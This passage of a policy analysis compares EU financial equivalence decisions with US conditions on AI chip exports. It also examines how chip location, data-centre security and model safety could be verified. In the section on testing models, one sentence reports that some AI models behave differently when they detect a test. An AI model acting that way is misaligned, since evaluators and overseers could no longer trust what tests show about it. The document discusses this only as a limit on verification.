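After 30 April 2012, EU institutions could not use ratings from countries that ESMA had not approved for endorsement. Japan, Australia, the United States, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore had qualified by mid-March. The banking lobby AFME (2012) welcomed the March approvals because they could save banks from several increases in required capital. Argentina and Mexico followed, and ESMA (2012) approved Brazil three days before the deadline.

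ESMA required a cooperation agreement with each national regulator in Argentina, Mexico and Brazil before approval, so that the two sides could exchange information about the agencies they supervised. The EU clearly secured those agreements. The approvals also show that the three countries' rules met the EU's standard in 2012, but not that the countries had written them to meet it.

The best-documented legal change was in the United States. In May 2010 ESMA's predecessor found that American rules for rating agencies fell short on rating quality, rating methods and disclosure. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power to punish rating agencies and created an office to review each agency every year and publish the results. ESMA gave positive advice in 2012, and the European Commission recognised the American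 rules that October.

Wang considers this a successful export of European rules and traces many of the act's provisions to talks with the EU. But two months is very little time for a foreign regulator's advice to shape an act of Congress, even if the talks began earlier, and American lawmakers had their own reasons to regulate the agencies more strictly after the financial crisis. Wang also reports that the EU had assured the US government it would soon grant equivalence, so the US had little reason to expect a refusal. European pressure probably influenced some details of the reform but did not cause it.

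The EU's tightening of its law in 2013 is a better test of its influence, because foreign governments had to decide whether to follow the higher standard. ESMA reassessed nine jurisdictions before the new requirements applied to them in June 2018. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that ESMA found only Mexico, the United States, Hong Kong and Japan equivalent under the revised standard. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore lost their equivalence in 2019 after choosing not to amend their laws.

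The European Commission attributes that choice to the small amount of business at stake. Only two American agencies, one Japanese agency and one Mexican agency were using certification when ESMA made its reassessment. The five governments would therefore have had to rewrite their laws to preserve an option that none of their agencies used. A chip supplier that raised its standards could expect a similar response from countries that buy few advanced chips.

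### The 2016 agreement on clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and guarantees that each will get what the other owes. To protect itself, it collects deposits, called margin, from the banks and brokers that are its members. After the 2008 crisis, the United States and the EU pushed more derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) through clearing houses. They also applied their rules to foreign clearing houses. American regulators required foreign clearing houses to register if they cleared swaps, a common type of derivative, for American customers. The EU made it more expensive for its banks to use foreign clearing houses that it hadn't recognised.

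ESMA's technical advice, summarised in CMS's *ESMA advice on the equivalence of the regulatory regimes for OTC derivatives*, proposed conditional equivalence for both Hong Kong and the United States. The Commission approved Hong Kong in October 2014, one of ten jurisdictions it recognised in 2014 and 2015. It considered these ten markets less risky for the EU, but withheld approval from the United States while it sought further concessions.

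According to Mondaq's *Update on third country equivalence under EMIR*, the main obstacle was how many days of price movements the margin on exchange-traded contracts had to cover. The EU required at least two days and the United States one. But American clearing houses collected gross margin from clients, counting each client's position separately, while EU rules allowed net margin, which lets clients' opposite positions cancel out.

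Suppose a broker has one client who has bought 100 contracts and another who has sold 80, and each contract could lose $1,000 over one day or $1,400 over two. An American clearing house would collect the one-day loss on all 180 contracts, or $180,000. A European one collecting net margin would collect the two-day loss on only the difference of 20 contracts, or $28,000. The one-day rule can therefore require the larger deposit. But when a broker trades for itself, there are no separate clients to count, so the shorter period means less margin.

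The settlement followed this logic. On 10 February 2016, after more than three years of talks, the European Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American derivatives regulator, announced a common approach. According to the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016), an American clearing house that wanted EU recognition had to confirm that its internal rules ensured three things:

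- It would collect two days' margin on members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives.
- It would limit the risk of margin demands rising sharply in a crisis and making the crisis worse.
- It would hold enough resources to survive the default of the two members to which it was most exposed, a standard known as "cover 2".

The conditions did not apply to American farm commodity contracts traded and cleared within the United States. The two regulators justified this by saying the contracts were important to American farmers and only weakly linked to the rest of the financial system.

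| Issue | What changed on the American side | What changed on the European side |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on members' own positions | Clearing houses seeking EU recognition had to use two days | Nothing |
| Margin on clients' positions | Nothing | The Commission accepted one-day gross margin, and ESMA moved to let EU clearing houses use it for some accounts |
| Resources for defaults | The CFTC required cover 2 from certain important clearing houses | The Commission recognised only clearing houses that met cover 2 |
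| Whose rules apply | EU clearing houses could meet many CFTC requirements by following EU law | US clearing houses could serve EU customers mainly under US rules |

The EU changed its rule on client margin to protect its own industry. In the example above, a client would pay $1,400 a contract at a European clearing house and $1,000 at an American one, so it might move its business to the US.

On the scale of compliance depth, the two-day requirement reached the practice of clearing houses that wanted European business but did not become American law. An American clearing house without European customers could still collect one day's margin. Cover 2 went further because the CFTC put it into its own rules. Wang credits the negotiations for that change, but both sides had based their systems on the same international principles, so American regulators already partly accepted what the EU was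 asking for.

### When foreign regulators converge, bargain or refuse

Quaglia (2015) argues that the EU adopted equivalence rules after the financial crisis to restore stability at home while keeping its financial industry competitive. These aims can conflict, which helps explain why the Commission might overlook weaknesses in foreign rules when refusing to recognise those rules would hurt EU banks. But this argument explains the EU's motives and doesn't establish how foreign regulators respond.

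In *Muscle Matters*, Posner and Quaglia (2025) rated American and European rules in 11 areas of transatlantic finance by how easily foreign firms could operate under them. In 2014, 16 of the 22 sets of rules did little to help foreign firms. By 2020, that number had fallen to four. In seven areas, the two sides had moved towards accepting or matching each other's rules, and in all seven, both had already built up similar powers to set and enforce terms for foreign firms.

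A correlation across seven areas is weak evidence of cause, so Posner and Quaglia also traced the sequence of events in derivatives and insurance. In both, each side tried to impose its rules, failed, and then made concessions to avoid splitting the market. In insurance, the EU threatened not to recognise American rules, and US regulators threatened to retaliate. In 2014 a European official proposed that the EU recognise American supervision and that the United States, in exchange, stop requiring extra collateral from European reinsurers, which insure other insurers. A formal agreement followed in 2017.

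Posner and Quaglia considered whether industry lobbying could explain the pattern instead. Financial firms wanted easier cross-border business and looser rules, but by 2020 they had gained little of the loosening they wanted. This suggests that mutual recognition doesn't have to lower standards.

Credit ratings were one of two areas that did not open up further. Posner and Quaglia note that only the EU had gained new powers over foreign firms in this area, and that American agencies dominated the industry. Wang nevertheless considers credit ratings a success for the EU. The two findings are compatible because a country can adopt another's standards without making it easier for foreign firms to operate.

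Smaller countries had less to bargain with, but Wang finds that Asian regulators often waited for the United States and the EU to agree and then adopted only the parts that suited their markets. Singapore warned that moving derivatives onto trading platforms too early could make them harder to trade. China required central clearing for some interest rate swaps but still let traders negotiate them privately. The EU could tolerate such differences because these markets posed little risk to it.

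The EU sometimes had to give way as well. When its margin rules exempted some European firms but not Asian ones, Japanese authorities and banks objected and signalled that they would look for alternatives. The dispute ended when the EU recognised Japan's rules.

Firms with somewhere else to trade could refuse conditions altogether. In 2014 the CFTC offered European trading platforms a way to keep American customers without full registration, but Wang reports that none had accepted by the deadline. The share of euro interest rate swaps traded between European firms rose from 71% in September 2013 to 85% in 2014. The two sides exempted each other's platforms only in 2017, after the CFTC's conditions had divided the market for several years without bringing European platforms under its rules.

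Wang sorts the EU's relationships into three types: convergence with Switzerland and smaller markets, defence against the United Kingdom, and negotiation with the United States. These types come from the few cases they are meant to explain, so they describe past behaviour better than they predict what another country would do.

In *Equivalence in the area of financial services*, the legal scholar Francesco Pennesi examines whether the EU's procedural safeguards, beginning with its assessment of foreign rules, protect the EU's own financial stability. Equivalence could succeed by that measure without changing any law abroad.

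### The United Kingdom after Brexit

The United Kingdom's experience suggests that equivalence decisions do not depend only on the quality of a country's rules. The UK kept much of the EU's financial law when it left, but Wang reports that the Commission has not recognised British trading venues under its share and derivatives trading rules. It has recognised British clearing houses, but only for limited periods.

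Wang attributes the difference to how much the EU depends on London. About 95% of EU companies that went public between 2021 and 2023 chose an EU market for their main listing, so the EU could do without British exchanges. It relied more on British clearing houses, which handled 75.8% of the €91 trillion in euro-denominated contracts recorded at the end of 2023, compared with 18.3% for EU clearing houses.

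In January 2025 the Commission extended its recognition of British clearing houses until 30 June 2028. This was the third extension, according to PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly*. The stated purpose, according to EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties*, was to avoid instability while a new law made EU clearing more attractive and reduced reliance on London.

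A fair objection is that such decisions follow politics as much as the quality of a country's rules. DCU Brexit Institute's *The importance of being equivalent* calls the process "somewhat politicised" at times, and the Swiss stock exchange lost its recognition in 2019 during a dispute over a wider treaty. A 2020 policy brief from ECMI, a research institute on capital markets, points out that the EU never designed equivalence for a former member like the UK, which has Europe's main financial centre.

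The European Commission calls equivalence "primarily a risk management exercise" and says it must consider sanctions, money laundering and tax policy as well as a country's financial rules. On this view, a market that EU firms use heavily deserves stricter treatment because its failures would spread. Wang adds that the Commission considers how a country's rules are likely to change, and Britain had begun to depart from EU law.

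This is a reasonable defence of treating London more strictly than Singapore. It explains less well why London received approval for clearing, where the EU was most exposed, but not for share trading, where it was much less exposed. The Commission answers that suddenly losing access to British clearing would have threatened stability. That is probably true, but it means the EU's need for a service can matter more than the rules that govern it. A government deciding whether to rewrite its laws therefore can't be sure that good rules will earn recognition.

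### What chip conditions have in common with equivalence

Equivalence usually involves narrower questions than data adequacy. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether a clearing house collects one day's margin or two than for the Commission to judge whether a country's courts and intelligence agencies respect privacy. Many chip conditions are just as specific as the margin rule, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's 15-minute alarm response or the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. None of them sets an equally specific test for the safety of a model.

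Financial regulators also deal with foreign counterparts. ESMA and Brazil's securities commission both supervise rating agencies, and their agreement lets them share what they learn. Privacy regulators have counterparts too, but the European Commission leads the adequacy talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), by contrast, mostly deals with exporters and data-centre companies. Government-to-government assurances most resemble the financial agreements, but the Diffusion Rule did not require a foreign AI regulator to take part in them.

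Like equivalence, chip conditions are one-sided, since the supplier's government alone decides. The balance of power between the United States and most chip importers also looks more like that between the EU and Brazil than that between the EU and the United States, so BIS has less need to compromise than the Commission had in 2016.

The largest difference is that a foreign firm follows its own country's rules under equivalence, but would have followed US standards under the Diffusion Rule. A country needs binding rules and a capable supervisor of its own to gain equivalence, because the EU will rely on both. A data centre could have met the Diffusion Rule's security standards in a country with no AI law or AI regulator.

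## Checking whether importers keep their promises

American officials often have no local AI regulator to ask whether a foreign data centre operator is keeping its promises, so they have to send an inspector, rely on a paid auditor or trust the chipmaker. Some promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector can count the chips in a server hall but can't tell from visiting it whether a developer tested its model, or whether a thief copied the model's weights, since copying leaves the originals in place.

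### Inventories, site visits and customer lists

The simplest check on diversion is an inventory, which the Diffusion Rule would have required from validated companies. The operator lists its chips, and officials compare the list with sales records. Those records can be hard to follow. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

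A site visit is better evidence because someone sees the hardware, but it only shows where the chips are that day. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how one smuggler reportedly got 2,400 AI chips past inspectors. A Malaysian shell company bought the chips through a reseller, and the smuggler put them in a Malaysian data centre to pass inspection before they went to China.

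Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, so that a company can't hide violations beforehand. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the point is sound. But surprise alone wouldn't have been enough in Malaysia, where inspectors needed to return after the chips had left.

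American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought were likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can expose a smuggling route, but a tracker in the packaging can't follow a server once someone has unpacked it.

Customer lists are meant to show whether a buyer is renting its chips to a forbidden customer. Nvidia reportedly now demands these lists from neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, before it allocates any chips to them. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a report in The Information, and Nvidia has not published the requirement.

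A list of names doesn't prove who is behind them. CNAS notes that someone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it. A customer could also split its work between several providers so that each saw only a small part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would have to combine their counts to catch a customer that splits its work.

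### Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a form of geolocation that times a signal met all four.

The timing method works like this:

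1. A trusted server at a known location sends a message, or "ping", to the chip.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which identifies it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because that would require a faster signal.

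The method can rule out a country much more reliably than it can identify a building. An error of a third of a millisecond in the measured round-trip time shifts the estimate by more than 30 kilometres. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. An honest operator with a slow network may also be unable to prove that its chips are where they should be.

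Smugglers could disconnect the chips to avoid location checks. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that the checks would still help, because BIS could concentrate on the chips that had stopped replying. A more determined smuggler could extract the chips' secret keys and use them to send false replies from a permitted country. Doing this for thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive, though perhaps not for a government.

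CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks. Simulations can't establish how smugglers would respond in practice, and Feldgoise still recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious signal checks.

Location checks can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that could be providing ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases. This is a good reason to combine location checks with customer checks, but location checks are still useful because a chip that turns up in the wrong country is worth investigating.

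### How many chips have been diverted

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is about the bottom of the range. Most of the uncertainty is about the amount of undetected smuggling.

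In an earlier paper, described in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Part of the evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

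These estimates suggest that BIS has had trouble tracking even chips, the easiest thing on its list to check. They don't measure how often importers break their licence conditions, because smugglers could often buy chips in countries where no licence was needed.

Recent criminal cases involve large sums. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. The charges in both cases are allegations.

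American authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, over possible export control violations. The investigation does not establish that the company broke the law. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), BIS's November rule on renting chips does not name Megaspeed as its cause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged more generally at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

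### BIS's inspectors and budget

BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, who visit buyers and work with local authorities. In 2024 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, although smugglers were already using Malaysia and Singapore as routes to China. The officers, other BIS agents and embassy staff together carry out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, for every kind of controlled product from machine tools to aircraft parts.

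BIS handled close to 40,000 licence applications a year in the early 2020s, so it could make only a few checks for every hundred applications. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year to $235 million in 2026. The extra money will help, but BIS has to recruit and train people before it can send them to make checks, and under the November 2026 rule it must also process new applications from five countries.

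BIS can detect more than its number of visits suggests, because it also uses intelligence, trade data, tips from companies and voluntary disclosures. A visit based on a good tip is worth many random ones. But these sources mainly help find missing chips, and would rarely reveal a lapse in a data centre's security.

BIS also needs the host government's cooperation, since American officials have no police powers abroad. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can put a company on a warning list if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and can start moving it to a much stricter blacklist after another 60 days. A company can therefore lose access even if it would have let the inspectors in.

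rebuilding.tech's answer to the staff shortage is to have chipmakers do more of the work. It proposed letting buyers in riskier countries import only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, instead of the 1,700 that the Diffusion Rule allowed, unless the chips had certified security features. The manufacturer would have to demonstrate that the features worked. The proposal lost its legal basis with the rule, but it would have given Nvidia a commercial reason to make its chips easier to check.

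### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks by law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must help verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

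The bill leaves the choice of method to Commerce. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. These differ greatly in strength. An attestation would only give Commerce another promise from the company it was trying to check.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet passed this one, so tracking was still not legally required.

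The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

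Nvidia has objected more strongly to disabling chips remotely. It said a kill switch or secret backdoor would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That argument is weaker against a ping, which doesn't require the ability to turn a chip off. But any added feature can contain flaws, and R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that the bill could create new openings for attackers and that using the defence bill has limited debate.

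Some security companies support the bill because they think reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, the three firms that wrote to Congress in its favour, develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and lets operators verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News points out that the company has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. Only Nvidia's two newest chip families support the signed reports the software relies on, so older chips would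 be harder to verify.

Nvidia has better records and more technical knowledge than BIS, but it also earns money from every chip it sells. Sending location reports to BIS automatically would reduce this conflict of interest. Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will receive any data other than what BIS obtains in audits.

Honest buyers object mostly to delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but would gladly adopt Nvidia's monitoring software if it helped customers get chips. This is slight evidence that buyers will accept monitoring if it gets them chips faster.

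### Auditing the security of model weights

An auditor needs a standard for judging how well a developer protects its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the best-known one. It defines five security levels by the type of attacker a developer could probably stop, and gives an illustrative budget for each type.

| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Illustrative budget for one attack |
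|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

An auditor can start by checking for the measures RAND recommends, such as keeping few copies of a model's weights, limiting who can access them and running a programme to detect disloyal staff. The auditor can inspect the server room, read access logs and interview employees. A stronger audit includes a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to steal the weights or a harmless substitute file.

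A penetration test can prove that security is bad with one successful theft, but a failed attempt proves less. A data centre that keeps out a team with a $100,000 budget for a month may still be easy for a state to break into by bribing an engineer or tampering with equipment before delivery. No commercial auditor can imitate a billion-dollar attack, so a claim to have reached level five must rest largely on design reviews.

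An inspection result also goes out of date. An operator can pass, then hire a careless administrator and have its model weights stolen within weeks. Inspectors who return can notice missing chips, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. They may be unable to tell that a data centre's weights have been stolen unless the operator spots the copying as it happens or the model turns up elsewhere. Continuous monitoring of outgoing data would help more than frequent visits.

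The auditor should also be independent of the operator, like the accredited assessors that the Diffusion Rule would have required.

### Getting access to a model to test it

An outside evaluator can start by sending the model questions over the internet, as a customer would, to see whether ordinary users could get dangerous help. To test what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, the evaluator needs permission to fine-tune it or a version without the usual refusals. The evaluator may also need access to the developer's training records and the model's internal workings.

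Testing is again better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than at proving that it lacks one. When a model fails to help with a dangerous task, the tester may have asked badly or had too little time, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The developer could also release a different version from the one it submitted. An inspector could use a digital fingerprint of the tested weights to confirm that the data centre was running the same file, but any later update would change the fingerprint.

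Governments have relied mainly on cooperation to get access to models for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, and no law obliges them to take part. Requiring access through a chip licence would add a difficulty, because the licence holder or chip buyer is often a cloud operator with no right to hand over a customer's model. The operator would have to write testing rights into its customer contracts, which might be hard if its competitors didn't do the same.

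Inspectors can't tell from a chip count what the chips were used for or whether a developer followed safety standards. Suppose an inspector confirms that a data centre has 10,000 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The operator could equally use them for those 90 days to answer customers' questions. Even if a developer did train a model on them, the inspector couldn't tell from the count what data it used, what safeguards it added or what tests it ran.

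Electricity use is only slightly more informative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, or 0.6% of the 25 megawatts that 20,000 H100s draw. A much larger training run would stand out more, but meter readings can't show whether the electricity was used for training or for a climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

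Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity together does better. In one test where the operator cooperated, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to disguise its work.

A tamper-resistant meter on the chip could record the number of operations. H100s already have performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an operator who controls the firmware could interfere with them. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. CNAS describes another option, which is to limit how quickly a large group of chips can communicate, making it harder to train a frontier model on them.

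These tools could eventually verify how much training a company did, but not whether it tested the resulting model. Someone will still need access to the model itself to check that the company met any duty to evaluate it.

### India's refusal to let ESMA inspect its clearing houses

Even a country with satisfactory rules may refuse to let a foreign authority check them. The European Commission accepted India's rules for clearing houses as equivalent in December 2016, and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, then recognised six Indian clearing houses. The Reserve Bank of India supervises one of them, the Clearing Corporation of India (CCIL), which handles government bonds, currencies and interest rate contracts. Two other Indian authorities supervise the rest.

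After the EU amended its law on clearing houses in 2019, ESMA had to review the foreign clearing houses it had already recognised and reach new cooperation agreements with their supervisors. The supervisors had to agree to share information and to accept procedures for ESMA's investigations and on-site inspections, and for enforcing its decisions.

The Indian regulators refused because they considered their own supervision sufficient and did not want a foreign agency to have supervisory powers over institutions central to India's financial markets. ESMA argued that European banks had money at risk in these clearing houses and that it had no legal authority to recognise them without an agreement.

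On 31 October 2022 ESMA announced that it would withdraw recognition from all six clearing houses, effective 30 April 2023, because the agreements were missing. The Commission's 2016 decision that India's rules were equivalent stayed in force. After the withdrawal, European banks in India would no longer be able to use the clearing houses as direct members. German and French regulators gave their banks until the end of October 2024 to adjust.

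Britain had inherited similar requirements from EU law but settled sooner. In December 2023 the Bank of England signed an agreement with the Reserve Bank of India that let it rely on Indian supervision while protecting British financial stability. The EU changed its law in 2024 so that ESMA could ask for less from the supervisors of clearing houses that pose little risk to Europe, which probably made a compromise easier.

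ESMA and the Reserve Bank signed a new agreement in January 2026, at the time of an EU–India summit. The agreement meant CCIL could regain recognition, but it still had to apply and satisfy ESMA. The agreement couldn't cover the other five clearing houses, because the Reserve Bank doesn't supervise them.

India had met the EU's standard for the rules almost six years before ESMA's announcement. The dispute over inspection and enforcement took more than three years after the announcement to resolve, and it was resolved for only one regulator. A government can present a new rule as its own choice and have its own officials decide how to apply it. Both are harder when a foreign inspector can enter the building, demand records and help punish any violations.

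The comparison with chips is imperfect. CCIL serves a mainly Indian market, so India could refuse ESMA without much harm, while a country that lost access to advanced chips might suffer much more. BIS also usually wants to know where the chips are, which is far less intrusive than supervising a clearing house. Weight security audits and model tests would be closer to what India resisted, because the inspectors would see secret designs, staff records and possibly government work.

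A chip licence can make the buyer agree to inspections, but the buyer can't consent on its government's behalf. In India, the regulators refused inspections that the clearing houses themselves might have accepted. Britain solved this by relying on the local supervisor, and BIS could do something similar where the importing country has an agency that is able to inspect data centres and willing to share its findings.

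## Withdrawing access and whether the threat is believed

An inspector's report matters to an importer only if it may have consequences. The heaviest penalty a supplier can impose is withdrawing access, and importers will judge whether to believe that threat partly by how governments have used it before.

Revocation for cause, which means withdrawing access because the importer broke a condition, gives importers a reason to comply. Suppliers also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to the importer's conduct, such as a dispute between governments. That weakens the reason to comply, because an importer that may lose its chips whatever it does gains less by complying.

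Suppose a data centre company would lose $100 million if its access ended, and keeping its security promises costs $15 million. If it breaks them, there is a 20% chance that the supplier will find out and cut it off. There is also a 10% chance that the supplier will cut it off for an unrelated reason. Keeping its promises saves the company an expected $18 million (90% × 20% × $100 million), so it is worth the cost. If the chance of an unrelated withdrawal rises to 40%, keeping them saves only $12 million, and a company that cares only about money will break them.

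More generally, such a company complies if (1 − u) × q × L is greater than c, where u is the chance of an unrelated withdrawal, q is the chance that the supplier detects and punishes a breach, L is the loss from being cut off, and c is the cost of complying. A low chance of detection or a small penalty can therefore weaken the incentive to comply as much as political unpredictability can.

Unpredictable withdrawals discourage investments more when they take years to pay off. If a company has a 20% chance each year of losing access for reasons unrelated to its compliance with the standards, it has only a 33% chance of keeping access for five years. It might still hire guards, but it would hesitate to rebuild a server hall.

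### The court rulings against Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The EU has twice withdrawn American companies' easy access to personal data from the EU. Both times, a court made the decision after an individual complained.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to Ireland's data regulator in 2013 about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had just revealed how American intelligence agencies collected such data. An Irish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the Safe Harbor scheme for such transfers in October 2015. Lynskey and colleagues note that the Irish court had not expressly asked whether the scheme was valid, and that the Court of Justice annulled it on the technical ground that the European Commission had never explicitly stated that the United States offered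 adequate protection.

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016, nine months after the ruling. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, describes the main additions as more detailed rules for companies, stronger enforcement by American regulators, and an ombudsperson to handle complaints about government surveillance.

Schrems then revised the complaint. Companies had been using standard contract clauses to send data, and the Irish regulator came to doubt that these could protect people from American surveillance any better than Safe Harbor had, so it took the matter to court. In July 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the clauses but struck down Privacy Shield with immediate effect. It found that American law set no limits on the power to run certain foreign surveillance programmes and gave Europeans no adequate legal remedy. It also found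 that the ombudsperson was not independent enough, and doubted whether intelligence agencies had to obey the ombudsperson's decisions.

This time the replacement took almost three years. The Commission approved the current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023.

Data kept flowing throughout both gaps. After the 2015 ruling, many companies switched to contract clauses, which remained legal after 2020 if the sender assessed the risks in the destination country. Europe came closest to stopping a major flow in May 2023, when the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers to the United States within five months. The new framework arrived before that deadline, a decade after Schrems's first complaint, and Meta said it would rely on it.

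The rulings were still costly for businesses, which had to rewrite contracts and pay for legal advice, and couldn't be sure that a regulator would accept the result. Julie Brill, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the first ruling an "enormous shock" to many policymakers and companies.

The United States changed more after the second ruling than after the first. President Biden's Executive Order 14086, signed in October 2022, limited electronic surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate. It also provided for a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies and whose judges have some protection against dismissal. It is a considerable concession for a powerful government to change its rules on spying to preserve commercial data transfers. European pressure wasn't the only influence, since American companies also wanted legal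 certainty, but each reform closely followed the European court's list of objections.

The order is a much deeper form of compliance than a promise because it binds government agencies across the country. But a president can revoke it without asking Congress, so it is less durable than a statute.

Both rulings revoked access because US surveillance law fell short of the EU's standard, not because of how the companies in the schemes had behaved. Connolly's audit had found in 2008 that more than two-thirds of current Safe Harbor members failed basic checks, but that was not why the scheme ended seven years later. Companies that had followed every principle lost access on the same day as companies that had ignored them all. The rulings therefore gave the US government a strong reason to change its law, but gave individual companies almost no reason to keep their promises.

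### The Data Privacy Framework and the Commission's reluctance to revoke

In September 2025, the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected the first challenge to the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had asked the court to annul the framework, arguing that the new review court was not independent, that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval, and that American law gave too little protection against automated decisions. The General Court rejected all three arguments and held that a review after bulk collection was enough.

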